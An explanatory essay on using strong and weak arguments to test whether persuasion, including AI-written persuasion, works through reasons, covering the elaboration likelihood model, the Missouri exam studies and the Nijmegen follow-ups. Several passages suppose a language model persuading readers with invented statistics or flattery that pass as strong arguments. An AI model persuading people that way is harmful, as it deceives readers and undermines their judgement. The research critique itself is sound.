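# Strong and Weak Arguments as a Test of Whether AI Persuades Through Reasons

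## The test and the ideas behind it

Researchers test whether a message persuades through its reasons by writing two versions that argue for the same position, one with good reasons and one with poor ones. They randomly assign each person to one version and compare how far attitudes move. Psychologists began running this comparison in the late 1970s, with messages about university exams. In 2025 and 2026, researchers applied it to text from language models, the AI systems behind chatbots.

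Suppose a city is considering lowering the speed limit on residential streets from 50 km/h to 30, and a campaigner asks a language model for two short messages in favour. The first reads, "A car doing 30 can stop in about 13 metres, which a driver doing 50 covers before touching the brake. The lower limit costs drivers less than a minute per kilometre." The second reads, "The firm that makes the new signs strongly recommends the change. A man in the next town has slept better since his street went to 30. Drivers would also have more time to admire front gardens." (Both messages are invented, and the distances assume a dry road and a one-second reaction time.) Getting a model to write the first, stronger message takes little more than asking. *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (2025), for example, includes a prompt for logically sound, well-structured arguments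 backed by evidence.

Now suppose that both messages leave readers 6 percentage points more favourable to the limit than people who read neither, where a percentage point is one step on a 0–100 attitude scale. The strong–weak difference, which is the attitude change from the strong version minus the change from the weak one, is then zero. Replacing a stopping distance with a signmaker's endorsement made the message no less persuasive, so the persuasive effect must come from something the two versions share. It could be the fluent prose or the confident tone. It could also be the reminder that the limit is up for decision, which may have led readers to think of their own reasons. In that case, they reasoned well about the limit but ignored the message's arguments.

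### Why the comparison bears on manipulation

AI systems can change people's minds, at least in experiments. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, describes a British study of more than 42,000 people in which conversations with language models moved political attitudes by around 10 points on average. Much of the worry is about how the models do this. For Simon, persuasion gives people reasons that they can inspect and reject, while manipulation skips that process by deceiving them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, makes a similar distinction, in which rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence withstands the person's scrutiny, while manipulation bypasses or weakens their ability to reason, for instance by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information.

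An experiment can test that account. If evidence persuades only when it survives scrutiny, worse evidence should survive less often, so the weak message should persuade fewer people or change their views less.

The idea that manipulation bypasses reason is hard to defend, however, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) explains. Taken literally, bypassing reason includes subliminal advertising (if it worked as people imagine) but excludes guilt trips and nagging, which the target notices and thinks about. If the phrase means any non-rational influence, it also includes graphic pictures of what smoking does and even dressing up for a job interview. Some philosophers therefore define manipulation by its conflict with reason, without requiring that it bypass reason. Moti Gorin describes it as influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons", and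 Claudia Mills describes the manipulator as someone who offers "bad reasons, disguised as good". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also treats the line between manipulation and legitimate influence as contentious in practice.

Mills's version is the difficult one for the test. A campaigner who invents a crash statistic gives readers what looks to them like an excellent reason. Those readers may respond to reasons very well, and an experiment would find a large difference between strong and weak arguments, but the campaigner has still manipulated them. The comparison can detect only influence whose success does not depend on how good the reasons look to readers.

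### Reason-responsiveness as a counterfactual pattern

The term "reasons-responsive" comes from the debate over free will, where philosophers ask what kind of control makes a person responsible for an action. *Reasons-Responsiveness and the Challenge of Irrelevance* (2022) gives the usual definition, which is roughly that someone acts in a reasons-responsive way if she would have refrained in a range of situations where she had sufficient reason to refrain. For example, Emma is playing a video game, but she would stop if her best friend rang and needed a lift to hospital. Nobody rings, so she plays on. Her playing is still responsive to reasons because she would have stopped if her friend had needed her.

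The most influential theory of this kind, by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, divides the capacity into receptivity and reactivity. Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, explain the difference with a concert ticket that you buy for $50. If it had cost $5 million, you would have recognised the price as a reason not to buy it (receptivity) and kept your money for that reason (reactivity). Fischer and Ravizza also require the pattern of recognition to make sense. It would be odd for a buyer to see that $5 million is too much but not that $6 million is.

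The same account applies fairly easily to attitudes. Persuasion is reason-responsive if it would have less effect with worse reasons and more effect with better ones. A reader can fail at either of the two stages. She may not notice that a signmaker's endorsement is a poor reason, or she may notice, rate the message as weak, and still become more favorable to the speed limit. Asking her how strong the argument was can only detect the first failure. Her responses must also follow a sensible pattern. If poor reasons persuaded people less than good ones but terrible reasons persuaded them most, readers would be responding to something, but hardly to the merits of the reasons. An experiment with only two versions of a message cannot detect that pattern.

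The definition also concerns a difference within each reader that researchers cannot observe. Y(strong) is the attitude a given reader would hold after the strong message, and Y(weak) is the attitude she would hold after the weak one. Nobody can observe Y(strong) − Y(weak) for that reader, because reading one message changes her before she reads the other. Random assignment solves this problem only for groups. The difference between the two group averages estimates the average of Y(strong) − Y(weak), but an average of 4 points may mean that the strong message moved everyone 4 points further than the weak one, or that it moved one reader in five 20 points further and the rest responded equally to both.

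The philosopher Carolina Sartorio questions why it should matter what someone would have done in circumstances that did not arise. She imagines two killers who both shoot out of revenge. Frank would have held back if he had learned that his victim had five dependent children, but Insensitive Frank would have shot anyway. If responsibility depends only on what actually led to the shooting, this difference seems irrelevant. *Reasons-Responsiveness and the Challenge of Irrelevance* replies, following David Lewis's account of explanation, that the counterfactual gives information about the causes actually at work. Similarly, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of compatibilism, how someone would respond in other situations is evidence about what produced her conduct in this one. Whether or not this settles the free will debate, the persuasion experiment uses its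 weak message in the same way. The responses of people who read about signmakers and front gardens are evidence of what moved the people who read about stopping distances.

### The elaboration likelihood model

A person's responsiveness to reasons may not be fixed. Sartorio observes in *Situations and Responsiveness to Reasons* that classic experiments in social psychology suggest people are more sensitive to their situation, and less to reasons, than they suppose. The elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the 1980s, is a theory of when reasons have more influence. Its central variable is elaboration, the amount of thought a person gives to the arguments in a message.

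O'Keefe, in *Argumentation studies and dual-process models of persuasion*, describes elaboration as a continuum. Near the top, people in effect persuade themselves by examining the arguments and adding considerations of their own, which Petty and Cacioppo call the central route. Near the bottom, on the peripheral route, people rely on a simple rule, such as trusting experts or going along with what most others believe. The two routes are idealised extremes, and both kinds of process operate in the middle.

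Where a person sits on the scale depends on motivation and ability. People are more motivated when the issue affects them directly or when they enjoy thinking, a trait psychologists call "need for cognition". Ability rises with knowledge of the topic and falls with distraction. A parent on an affected street who knows something about road safety and reads the message in a quiet room will elaborate much more than a visitor who skims it while half listening to the radio.

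When elaboration is high, the outcome depends on whether the person's thoughts about the proposal are mostly favourable. Those thoughts depend partly on what she believed beforehand and partly on the arguments, because weak arguments provoke objections. When elaboration is low, peripheral cues matter more. These are features that can persuade without anyone weighing the arguments, such as an expert's name. The number of arguments can be one, since a long list looks impressive to someone who does not read it closely.

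The model predicts that as elaboration increases, the influence of argument quality grows and that of cues declines. This is a claim about relative weight, and O'Keefe stresses that the model still allows argument quality some effect on people who are barely thinking, and an expert's name some effect on people who are thinking hard. Shelly Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model, a close rival, drops the trade-off and allows the two processes to add to each other or interact.

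O'Keefe argues that peripheral persuasion is not inherently less rational, which seems a better view than equating the central route with rational persuasion and the peripheral route with manipulation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a paper on manipulative tactics in language models, comes close to equating them when it gives emotional framing, which works through peripheral cues rather than an argument's merits, as an example of how manipulation operates. But nobody can scrutinise every message, and a person with little time who trusts a road engineer on road safety is behaving sensibly, even though a worse argument from the same engineer would have persuaded her just as much. A small strong–weak difference among people who are not thinking much is therefore weak evidence that anyone has manipulated them.

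### The two-by-two design and its control group

To test the model, researchers vary whether the arguments are strong or weak and whether the conditions encourage high or low elaboration. To vary elaboration, they might tell half the readers that the new limit applies to their own street and the other half that it applies in a distant city. The invented averages below show the predicted support for the speed limit on a 0–100 scale.

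| | Strong arguments | Weak arguments | Strong–weak difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| High elaboration | 64 | 48 | 16 |
| Low elaboration | 57 | 53 | 4 |

The prediction is about the last column, where argument quality makes a difference of 16 points when people think hard and 4 when they do not. The gap between those differences, 16 − 4 = 12, is the interaction, and it is more informative than either difference alone. If the strong message did better only because it was more pleasant to read or a little longer, it should also do better with inattentive readers, perhaps by more than with attentive ones. An advantage that grows as people think more is more likely to come from their thinking about the arguments.

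Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann found this pattern with a magazine advertisement in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness* (1983). They varied the strength of the arguments for a product, its relevance to the undergraduates in the study, and, as a peripheral cue, whether sports celebrities or ordinary citizens endorsed it. Argument quality had more impact on students with high involvement, for whom the product was more relevant. The endorsers had more impact on those with low involvement, so the students who were less affected by the arguments still responded to the advertisement.

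The test also needs a control group that receives no message, because the 16-point difference in the top row could arise in two ways. If the control group averages 50, the strong message raised support by 14 points and the weak one lowered it by 2. If the control group averages 63, the strong message raised support by only 1 point and the weak one lowered it by 15. Readers distinguished good reasons from bad in both cases, but the good reasons persuaded them much only in the first. A control group also helps to interpret a difference of zero. If both messages leave support at 60 and the control group averages 50, both persuaded people equally despite their difference in quality. If the control group also averages 60, neither message raised support. Even with a control group, a difference of zero may reflect too few participants.

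The results also depend on what the control group sees. Akbulut and colleagues compared people who talked with a language model to people who read static information cards. Both the model and the cards favoured one side, so the comparison shows what a conversation adds to slanted text, but not how far either moved people from the views they would have held with no message.

### What counts as a good reason

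Most readers would agree that stopping distances are a better reason for a speed limit than front gardens, without asking for a definition of a strong argument. Experimenters need a definition, and they have used several.

- Pretested strength counts a message as strong if people in a pilot sample, told to think about it, have mostly favourable thoughts, a definition which *A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002) traces to Petty and Cacioppo and which invites a charge of circularity.
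- Perceived argument strength is how strong readers say an argument is, whatever its actual merits.
- Normative quality comes from standards independent of persuasive success, such as whether the evidence is relevant and sufficient and the source reliable.
- Desirability and likelihood separate how good a claimed consequence would be from how probable the argument makes it, two components that *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model* found mixed together in earlier experiments.
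- Factual accuracy depends on whether the claims in a message are true.
- Known answers let researchers judge advice by whether it points to the correct option, though good and bad advice may then argue for different positions.
- Expert ratings leave the verdict on an argument to people who know the subject.
- Information density is the number of fact-checkable claims in a message or conversation, true or false.

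The two speed-limit messages differ on several of these standards at once, so they are easy to tell apart but would make poor experimental materials. If the strong message persuaded more, the reason could be the relevance of the evidence, the signmaker's obvious interest in selling signs, or the small appeal of admiring gardens. O'Keefe found the same mixture of differences in the messages that Petty and Cacioppo used.

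## The university exam studies and the charge of circularity

Richard Petty, John Cacioppo and their colleagues built much of their case for the elaboration likelihood model on studies of one unwelcome proposal, a "senior comprehensive exam" that final-year students would have to pass in their main subject before they could graduate. The proposal suited research on undergraduates, who know enough about university life to judge claims about it. The researchers could also vary how much the exam mattered to them by changing its proposed start year.

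Petty and Cacioppo wrote short arguments, all in favour of the exam. *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak'* (2002) analyses eighteen of them, nine strong and nine weak, and quotes the first strong one in full. That argument cites a five-year study of Duke University by a "National Scholarship Achievement Board". After Duke introduced comprehensive exams, undergraduates' grade averages rose by 31%, while grades at comparable universities without the exams rose by only 8%. The argument suggests that the prospect of the exam made students work harder and staff teach better, and concludes that other universities would probably benefit too.

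The first weak argument claims that the exam would increase students' anxiety, which the researchers presented as a point in favour of the exam. All eighteen arguments have the same underlying form: the exam would have some effect, the effect is desirable, and so the exam is desirable. Higher grades and higher starting salaries, the effects claimed in two of the strong arguments, fit this form easily, but increased anxiety fits only if the reader considers it desirable.

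### The 1981 experiment

Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, tested 145 undergraduates at the University of Missouri. They told the students that the university's new chancellor wanted recommendations for policy changes, and that the psychology department was rating recordings of the recommendations for possible broadcast on campus radio. Each student then listened to one recording over headphones. The same man argued for the exam in every recording.

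The researchers varied the students' involvement, the source's expertise and the strength of the arguments. They told half the students that the changes would come the following year and the other half that they would come in ten years, long after these students had left. They attributed the report either to a class at a local high school or to the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education, chaired by a Princeton professor. The strong version relied on statistics and other data, including a claim that the exams had reversed a decline in achievement-test scores at other universities. The weak version relied more on opinions and examples, such as a friend of the author's who had taken a comprehensive exam and now had a prestigious academic job. Both versions had eight arguments and were the same length, since a longer list can itself act as a peripheral cue.

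Afterwards, the students rated the exam on several scales. The researchers combined these ratings into one standardised score, where 0 is the average for everyone tested and 1 is roughly one standard deviation above it.

| Involvement and source | Strong arguments | Weak arguments | Strong–weak difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, Carnegie Commission | 0.64 | −0.38 | 1.02 |
| High, high school class | 0.61 | −0.58 | 1.19 |
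| Low, Carnegie Commission | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Low, high school class | −0.12 | −0.64 | 0.52 |

Averaged over the two sources, strong arguments scored about 1.1 higher than weak ones among students who expected to face the exam and 0.3 higher among those who did not. This interaction between argument strength and expecting the exam was statistically significant (p < 0.02). The effect of the source was smaller among students who expected the exam (about 0.1) than among those who did not (about 0.7). In the latter group, weak arguments from the Carnegie Commission scored higher than strong ones from the high school class (0.25 against −0.12), but with about 18 students in each condition, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

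A control group of 18 students, who heard no recording, averaged −0.18. Under high involvement, the strong arguments left students about 0.8 above the control group and the weak ones left them about 0.3 below it. Most of the difference came from the strong arguments persuading students, and only the two groups in which involved students heard strong arguments differed reliably from the control group. The comparison has a flaw, because Petty and colleagues added the control group about two years later, when the journal's reviewers suggested it. However, its answers did not differ significantly from those of a control group in a pilot study run at the time of the main experiment.

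Memory does not seem to explain the results. Students recalled more of the strong arguments than of the weak ones (4.2 against 3.2), but involved students recalled no more than uninvolved ones. Within each version, students who remembered more arguments were no more likely to agree. Agreement apparently depended on what students thought of the arguments.

### How an argument came to count as strong

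Before the experiment, the researchers tested a larger pool of arguments on other people. They took the strong arguments from those that had prompted mainly favourable thoughts and the weak ones from those that had prompted mainly counterarguments. This is pretested strength, as Petty and Cacioppo defined it. Nobody assessed the logic of the arguments beforehand, and O'Keefe points out that Petty and Cacioppo acknowledged that they "have ignored the specific qualities that render some arguments cogent and others specious".

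O'Keefe had objected to this definition in a 1990 textbook on persuasion. His objection goes as follows:

1. Researchers call a message strong if people who think about it carefully have mostly favourable thoughts.
2. According to the elaboration likelihood model, the attitudes of people who think carefully depend on whether their thoughts are favourable.
3. Among people who think carefully, therefore, a strong message is bound to persuade more than a weak one.
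4. If an experiment finds no difference, the researchers will not give up the model. They will conclude that the arguments were not really strong and weak, or that the participants were not really thinking.

*A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak'* quotes a passage in which O'Keefe wrote that announcing that strong arguments persuade careful thinkers better is rather like announcing that "Bachelors have been found to be unmarried".

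The speed-limit campaign shows how little the finding would mean. Suppose people in a town warm to any argument that mentions children and distrust any argument with a number in it. In a researcher's pretest there, "Children in the next town painted pictures of the new signs" prompts mostly favourable thoughts, so she labels it strong. The stopping distances prompt thoughts like "you can prove anything with figures", so she labels them weak. She then asks other residents to think carefully and finds that the strong arguments persuade them more than the weak ones. Her result is correct by her own definition, even though the residents reason very badly.

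The comparison with bachelors is a little too harsh, though. Petty and Cacioppo defined an argument's strength by the thoughts it produced, but the experiment measured attitudes. Someone could have favorable thoughts about the exam and still oppose it, so step 2 is a psychological claim that could be false. The pretest and the experiment also used different people, who could have responded to the arguments differently. If strong arguments persuade careful thinkers more than weak ones do, this confirms that a second sample reacts much like the first and that those reactions carry over into attitudes. That is an empirical finding, but it isn't evidence that anyone can tell good reasons from bad ones.

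### Argument quality as a tool

The reply on behalf of the exam studies is that they were never about what makes an argument good. Petty and Cacioppo wanted to know when people think about a message, and they needed something that would affect people who were thinking and leave the others more or less unmoved. Areni (2003), in *The Effects of Structural and Grammatical Variables on Persuasion*, describes the practice in similar terms: researchers have generally used argument quality as a convenient methodological tool and have not treated it as a meaningful concept. (For Areni this is a complaint, since people who write advertisements need to know why one argument persuades better than another.)

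Suppose a landlord wants to know whether tenants read their leases, so he gives half of them the ordinary lease and the other half a lease with an extra clause requiring them to wash his car every Sunday. If both groups sign equally often, they probably aren't reading. If the second group signs less often, at least some of them are. He can run this test without a theory of fair contracts. He only needs a clause that readers will dislike, which he could find by asking a few people beforehand. The exam studies use weak arguments for the same purpose, to test whether people are paying attention to what they read, and a pretest is a sensible way to choose arguments for that.

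This reply seems right to me as an account of the method.

It also makes the interaction the result that matters in the exam studies. The landlord learns nothing from the fact that people dislike washing his car, but he does learn something if tenants who sign at home object to the clause more often than tenants who sign in a hurry at his office.

The pretest did not guarantee that argument strength would interact with involvement. Its participants were thinking about the arguments, so their reactions are little evidence of how students with no stake in the exam would respond. The strong–weak difference could have been equally large in both involvement conditions, or larger among the uninvolved students. It could also have changed in unexpected ways. In another experiment that Petty and colleagues mention from their own work, rhetorical questions made people think more about a message when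 involvement was low but interfered with their thinking when it was high.

Part of O'Keefe's objection still applies, however. If the interaction had not appeared, the researchers could have said that the involvement manipulation had failed. They did ask students how likely the exam was to arrive during their time at the university, and the involved students gave higher answers (5.5 against 2.7 on an 11-point scale). This confirms that the students had noticed the date, but not that they thought harder because of it. Recall did not vary with involvement, so it is not evidence of extra thought either. In this experiment, the main evidence that involved students thought more about the arguments is that the arguments affected them more, which is the effect that extra thought is supposed to explain. A separate measure of thinking would strengthen the case. Petty and Cacioppo had some evidence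 of that kind from 1979, when they found that people's thoughts about a message predicted their agreement better on issues of high personal importance.

The tool can also miss biased thinking. In *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, a chapter of their 1986 book, Petty and Cacioppo allow that people sometimes examine a message fairly objectively and at other times let their initial attitude guide them. A student determined to avoid the exam may think hard about the Duke figures and the friend with the prestigious job, and find fault with both. His strong–weak difference would be small despite all his thinking. A large difference is therefore a sign of thinking that is at least partly open to the arguments, while a small one may come from inattention or bias.

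### From persuasive reasons to good ones

The 1981 interaction is decent evidence that involved students responded to the content of the arguments. But students who heard the strong arguments also rated the speaker as better qualified (7.6 against 4.9), and this gap was larger than the one between the Carnegie Commission and the high school class (6.8 against 5.7). Perhaps strong arguments persuaded students partly by making the speaker look competent. The speaker's credentials made little difference to involved students' attitudes, though, so the speaker's apparent competence probably accounts for only a small part of the effect.

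The interaction found in Missouri does not establish that the students responded to good reasons. People who pay more attention apply their own standards more thoroughly, whether those standards are good or bad. In the imaginary town, residents who expected the limit on their own street would study the messages more closely than the rest. The paintings of road signs would persuade them more than the stopping distances, by a wider margin than among other residents, which would produce the same pattern as in Missouri.

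O'Keefe does not believe that Missouri was like that town. He thinks the strong exam arguments are plainly better than the weak ones by ordinary standards, and that this most plausibly explains their success. The 2002 analysis of the eighteen arguments supports him on the first point. But the explanation needs its own test, because the arguments differ in many ways and any of these differences could have made the strong ones more persuasive. O'Keefe therefore separates the question of what made these particular messages persuasive from the question of how far arguments that are good by an independent standard persuade people.

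He also argues that the answers are likely to diverge because even people who are thinking carefully tend to give a single example too much weight relative to a statistical summary of many cases. A pretest would build that mistake into the definition of quality. If one moving story about a cyclist prompted more favourable thoughts than ten years of crash records, the story would count as the strong argument and the records as the weak one. In the exam materials, the statistics happened to be the strong arguments, but pretesting does not ensure this.

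The pretest also does not ensure that a strong argument is sound, or even true. Grades at Duke could have risen because of more generous marking, which would be no reason to introduce the exam elsewhere. Listeners in their cubicles had no way to check the figures, and the argument would have passed the pretest just as easily if nobody had conducted the study.

### What the weak arguments contained

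The weak arguments raise a different problem. In *The Importance and Use of Normative Criteria to Manipulate Argument Quality*, Hoeken, Hornikx and Linders (2020) examined weak arguments from persuasion studies. Some described consequences that were less favourable than those in the strong version, some described consequences that were irrelevant to the participants, and some described undesirable consequences and so worked as counterarguments.

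The anxiety argument looks like a case of this last sort. It nominally supports the exam, as the Duke argument does, but a student who learns that the exam will make people more anxious has learned a reason to oppose it. If she then opposes it, she has responded sensibly to the information, but the experiment has compared a case for the exam with something close to a case against it.

Such materials make the strong–weak difference larger and the test easier to pass. A student needs only to know what she wants to prefer higher grades to more anxiety, but she has to examine the link between the evidence and the conclusion to notice that a rise in grades might have another cause. An experiment with arguments like the anxiety one can produce a large difference even if nobody examines that link. The distinction between how desirable a consequence is and how likely the argument makes it is therefore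 important for finding out which flaws people can detect.

But disguised counterarguments cannot easily explain all of the 1981 result, because the drop below the control group makes up only a little over a quarter of the difference between strong and weak arguments among involved students.

Differences also seem to shrink when researchers define argument quality independently. In *The impact of argument strength in health communication*, Hoeken concludes that arguments that better meet normative criteria are more convincing, but that the differences are relatively small and appear only when the audience is paying attention. A difference of more than one standard deviation, like the one among involved students in Missouri, is therefore a poor guide to how much sound reasoning adds to a message.

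### Sorting AI messages by pretest

Suppose a researcher has a language model write 100 messages in favour of the 30 km/h limit. She asks pilot readers to list their thoughts about each message. She labels the twenty messages that drew the most favourable thoughts strong and the twenty that drew the least favourable weak, then shows both sets to new readers. The strong messages raise support by 9 percentage points and the weak ones by 2. She concludes that the model persuades people rationally, because better arguments persuaded them more.

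Her 7-point difference does not support that conclusion. She chose the strong messages because readers had reacted well to them, and other readers then reacted well to them too. This would have happened whatever the first readers liked about them. Some of the messages might have been rated strong because of an invented crash statistic, like the campaigner's. If most of them were, the researcher has measured how well fabricated evidence works and reported it as evidence of rational persuasion.

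Flattery could have the same effect. "People who care about their neighbours already understand why this matters" may prompt many favourable thoughts, including some about the reader herself, without giving any reason for the limit. The exam researchers at least matched their two versions for length and checked that they were equally easy to follow. Messages a model writes freely may also differ in tone, polish and confidence, and any of these that readers enjoy will improve a message's pretest result.

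The problem gets worse if the researcher instructs the model to write messages that will prompt favourable thoughts, because the model is then aiming directly at her measure of quality. A model that is better at misleading people would produce "stronger" arguments and a larger difference, which she would take as evidence that its persuasion was more rational.

AI researchers can still use pretested messages as the exam studies did, to test how closely readers scrutinise a text. If a researcher told half her readers that a person had written the messages and the other half that an AI had, and the strong–weak difference was smaller in the AI group, she would have some evidence that the label made people scrutinise the text less, or less openly. To make a claim about good reasons, she would have to sort the messages before seeing how anyone reacted to them, for example by asking fact-checkers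 which claims were true and whether they supported the limit. The accurate, relevant messages might then be no more persuasive than the rest, or even less so.

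## The Dutch exam experiments: desirable consequences and likely ones

In *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model* (1988), Charles Areni and Richard Lutz had participants rate on seven-point scales how good or bad each consequence in the exam arguments would be, and how likely the exam was to bring it about. The strong arguments scored higher than the weak ones on desirability, but the two sets did not differ on likelihood, even though the strong set relied on statistics and the weak set on opinions and anecdotes.

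Areni and Lutz concluded that Petty and Cacioppo had varied only how desirable the consequences were. They also suggested that readers might miss differences in likelihood because judging how likely a consequence is, or whether an argument is coherent, takes more motivation and ability than judging how desirable a consequence is.

### Likelihood times desirability

The distinction owes a good deal to a theory of attitudes that the psychologists Martin Fishbein and Icek Ajzen set out in 1975. According to this theory, often called the expectancy-value model, a person's attitude to a proposal depends on the consequences she associates with it. For each one, she multiplies how likely she thinks it is (L) by how desirable she finds it (D), and her attitude is the sum:

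attitude = L₁D₁ + L₂D₂ + … + LₙDₙ

L runs from 0 to 1. D can run from −3 for a very bad consequence to +3 for a very good one.

Suppose a message argues that the 30 km/h limit will prevent serious injuries. A reader rates the desirability of that outcome at 3 and, having seen good evidence, its likelihood at 0.9, so it adds 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 to her attitude. The writer could weaken the message in two ways. He could keep the quality of the evidence but promise a less desirable outcome, such as less tyre noise, with a desirability of 1, which lowers the contribution to 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Or he could keep the claim about injuries but replace the evidence with a neighbour's hunch, which lowers the likelihood to 0.3 and the contribution to 0.3 × 3 = 0.9. A reader who weighs both desirability and likelihood should respond equally to the two changes. If she is less persuaded only when the outcome is less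 desirable, she is responding to how good the outcome sounds and ignoring the evidence for it.

Oddly, the formula implies that better evidence for an argument like the one about anxiety makes the exam less popular. If a student gives extra anxiety a desirability of −2, good evidence for it (L = 0.9) contributes −1.8 to her attitude, while poor evidence (L = 0.3) contributes only −0.6.

L is also the reader's own estimate, so a gullible reader can follow the formula perfectly. As Areni later complained, this approach offered little guidance on how to construct arguments that would persuade an audience to accept such beliefs. An experimenter needs a standard for evidence to do that.

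### Critical questions for eighteen arguments

Argumentation theory uses critical questions, which *Critical Questions Generation* (2024) describes as questions that help to judge whether an argument is acceptable or fallacious. Each common pattern of argument, or scheme, has its own list. For an argument that relies on an authority, one question is whether the authority has the expertise to judge the matter. For an argument from cause to effect, one question is whether the cause is generally enough to make the effect likely.

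In *A Normative And Empirical Approach*, Renske van Enschot, Lettica Hustinx and Hans Hoeken of the University of Nijmegen applied such questions to Petty and Cacioppo's eighteen arguments. Two judges, one of them a lecturer in argumentation, identified the schemes each argument used and answered the questions that the argumentation scholars Schellens and Verhoeven had attached to those schemes.

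The judges gave even strong arguments some bad marks. In the Duke argument, for example, they saw no reason to doubt that grades had risen. But they decided that the rise could have happened without harder work and better teaching, which were the argument's explanation, and that other explanations were plausible, such as students no longer wasting time on irrelevant subjects.

The judges scored each answer as positive, negative or neutral for the argument. The researchers then sorted the questions by whether they concerned the likelihood of the consequence or its desirability.

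| Average share of answers | Strong arguments | Weak arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, about likelihood | 54.8% | 35.3% |
| Positive, about desirability | 34.8% | 36.1% |
| Negative, about likelihood | 3.0% | 14.6% |
| Negative, about desirability | 0.0% | 10.7% |

The weak arguments had more flaws of both sorts, and slightly more of their flaws concerned likelihood than desirability. This seems to contradict Areni and Lutz, but van Enschot and colleagues point out that the two studies used different judges. Areni and Lutz asked ordinary readers, who may have overlooked flaws that a lecturer in argumentation found. The exact percentages depend on the judgement of two people, though readers don't need much expertise to see that a friend's prestigious job is poor evidence about an exam.

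### Weakening only the evidence

The 1981 students could therefore have been reacting to unattractive consequences, poor evidence or both. To separate these, the Nijmegen researchers wrote new messages in favour of a compulsory oral exam. Every version presented the same three desirable consequences. The researchers started from Petty and Cacioppo's strong arguments and repaired some of the weaknesses that the judges had found. For the weak version, they then used the critical questions to undermine the support for each consequence.

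| Claimed benefit | Strong version | Weak version |
|---|---|---|
| Grade averages rise by 34% | Grades at a university that introduced the exam | The same figure, plus a sentence saying that the university replaced all lectures with tutorials in the same period |
| Teaching improves | The Ministry of Education | A teacher at Ghent University, who is hardly a reliable judge of their own improvement |
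| Graduates start on higher salaries | Examples from the universities of Brussels and Leuven | One example from a hotel and catering school in Brussels, which isn't a university |

The researchers first ran pilot tests to check whether readers saw the flaws, and adjusted the text. Sixty Nijmegen students then each read one message. The researchers told half of them that the exam would start at their own university the following year, and the other half that it would start in Leiden in about ten years. The students then spent about three minutes listing their thoughts, marked each thought as positive, negative or neutral, and rated the exam.

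Weakening the evidence had no detectable effect. Students who read the weak version were about as favourable to the exam as those who read the strong one, whether or not they expected to take it, and they listed about as many positive and negative thoughts. The measures do seem meaningful, because students with more positive thoughts also rated the exam more highly (a correlation of 0.59). But the thoughts had little to do with the quality of the evidence. Only 2 of the 302 thoughts listed mentioned a planted flaw. Only half the students had read a flawed version, so a fairer count is 2 out of roughly 150, which is still very few.

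In Fischer and Ravizza's terms, this looks like a failure of receptivity. If students had noticed the tutorials and carried on regardless, more of them would presumably have said so in writing. Their silence isn't conclusive, because the researchers asked for thoughts about the subject of the message. Students who had just learned that they faced a heavy oral exam had more pressing things to write about than doubts about Ghent. Some of the involved students rated the exam as sensible and good but also unwanted and unpleasant.

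There are also reasons to be cautious about the null result. It comes from comparing 30 students with 30 others, and a comparison that small could miss a moderate effect. There was no control group, so it is unclear whether either version persuaded anyone. The students who expected to take the exam also reported only slightly more involvement than the others, a difference that is statistically significant only in a one-sided test (t = 1.82). Perhaps few of the sixty were thinking hard enough to notice a flaw.

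### Varying both components at once

Hustinx, van Enschot and Hoeken (2006) ran a larger experiment that varied desirability, likelihood and involvement independently. They divided 120 first-year students equally among eight versions of a text. They presented the text as a forthcoming article in the university newspaper and told the students they were helping to check the quality of its reporting. To vary involvement, they had the exam start either in Nijmegen the following year or in Groningen ten years later.

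In the high-desirability versions, the exam would lead to better grades, better teaching and higher starting salaries. In the low-desirability versions, it would lead to more fear of failure, lectures that ran 15 minutes longer and more frequent job changes. The support for these claims was either good or poor. Good support included figures from a large study, a big survey and the experience of six other universities. In one high-desirability version with poor support, a graduate, Anke Person, credited the exam with her distinction, and a lecturer in Stockholm reported that students had rated him more highly since the exam began.

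Students then rated the exam on seven-point scales.

| Component varied | Strong version | Weak version | Strong–weak difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desirability | 3.96 | 3.51 | 0.45 (p < 0.05) |
| Likelihood | 3.87 | 3.60 | 0.27 (p = 0.18) |

On a 0–100 scale, the differences would be about 7.5 and 4.5 points. The contrast was much sharper in the thoughts that students listed. Of 265 thoughts, 123 concerned the quality of the arguments about desirability and 22 concerned the quality of the arguments about likelihood. Hustinx and colleagues conclude that readers respond to how desirable the consequences are but not to how well the text supports them.

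The attitude ratings do not establish this, because the gap between the two differences, 0.45 and 0.27, could easily be chance. The reported test statistics imply a standard error of about 0.2 for each. Only one of the differences was statistically significant, but that does not show that they differ from each other.

The design also made an effect of likelihood hard to detect. Half of the students read about fear of failure and longer lectures, and if they disliked these, the expectancy-value formula predicts that better evidence would make them less favourable to the exam. Students rated the desirability of the consequences at 4.15 out of 5 in the attractive versions and 2.07 in the unattractive ones. If the midpoint of 3 counts as neutral, those are values of about +1.15 and −0.93. The benefit of better evidence in one half of the sample would then almost cancel out its harm in the other,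 so even perfectly rational students could have produced an average effect close to zero. The comparison between good and poor evidence for attractive consequences is therefore more informative. The 2002 experiment made that comparison, because all of its benefits were desirable, but it had only 60 students.

Involvement made no difference to the effect of either component. This is awkward for the elaboration likelihood model, which predicts that the more desirable arguments would have a larger advantage among students who expected to take the exam. Hustinx and colleagues infer that both groups read the text carefully. That's possible, and some first-years were worried or annoyed about the plan by the end of the session. But the average involvement ratings were 2.57 and 2.30 out of 5, a small difference for testing a prediction about high and low involvement.

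### Noticing poor evidence

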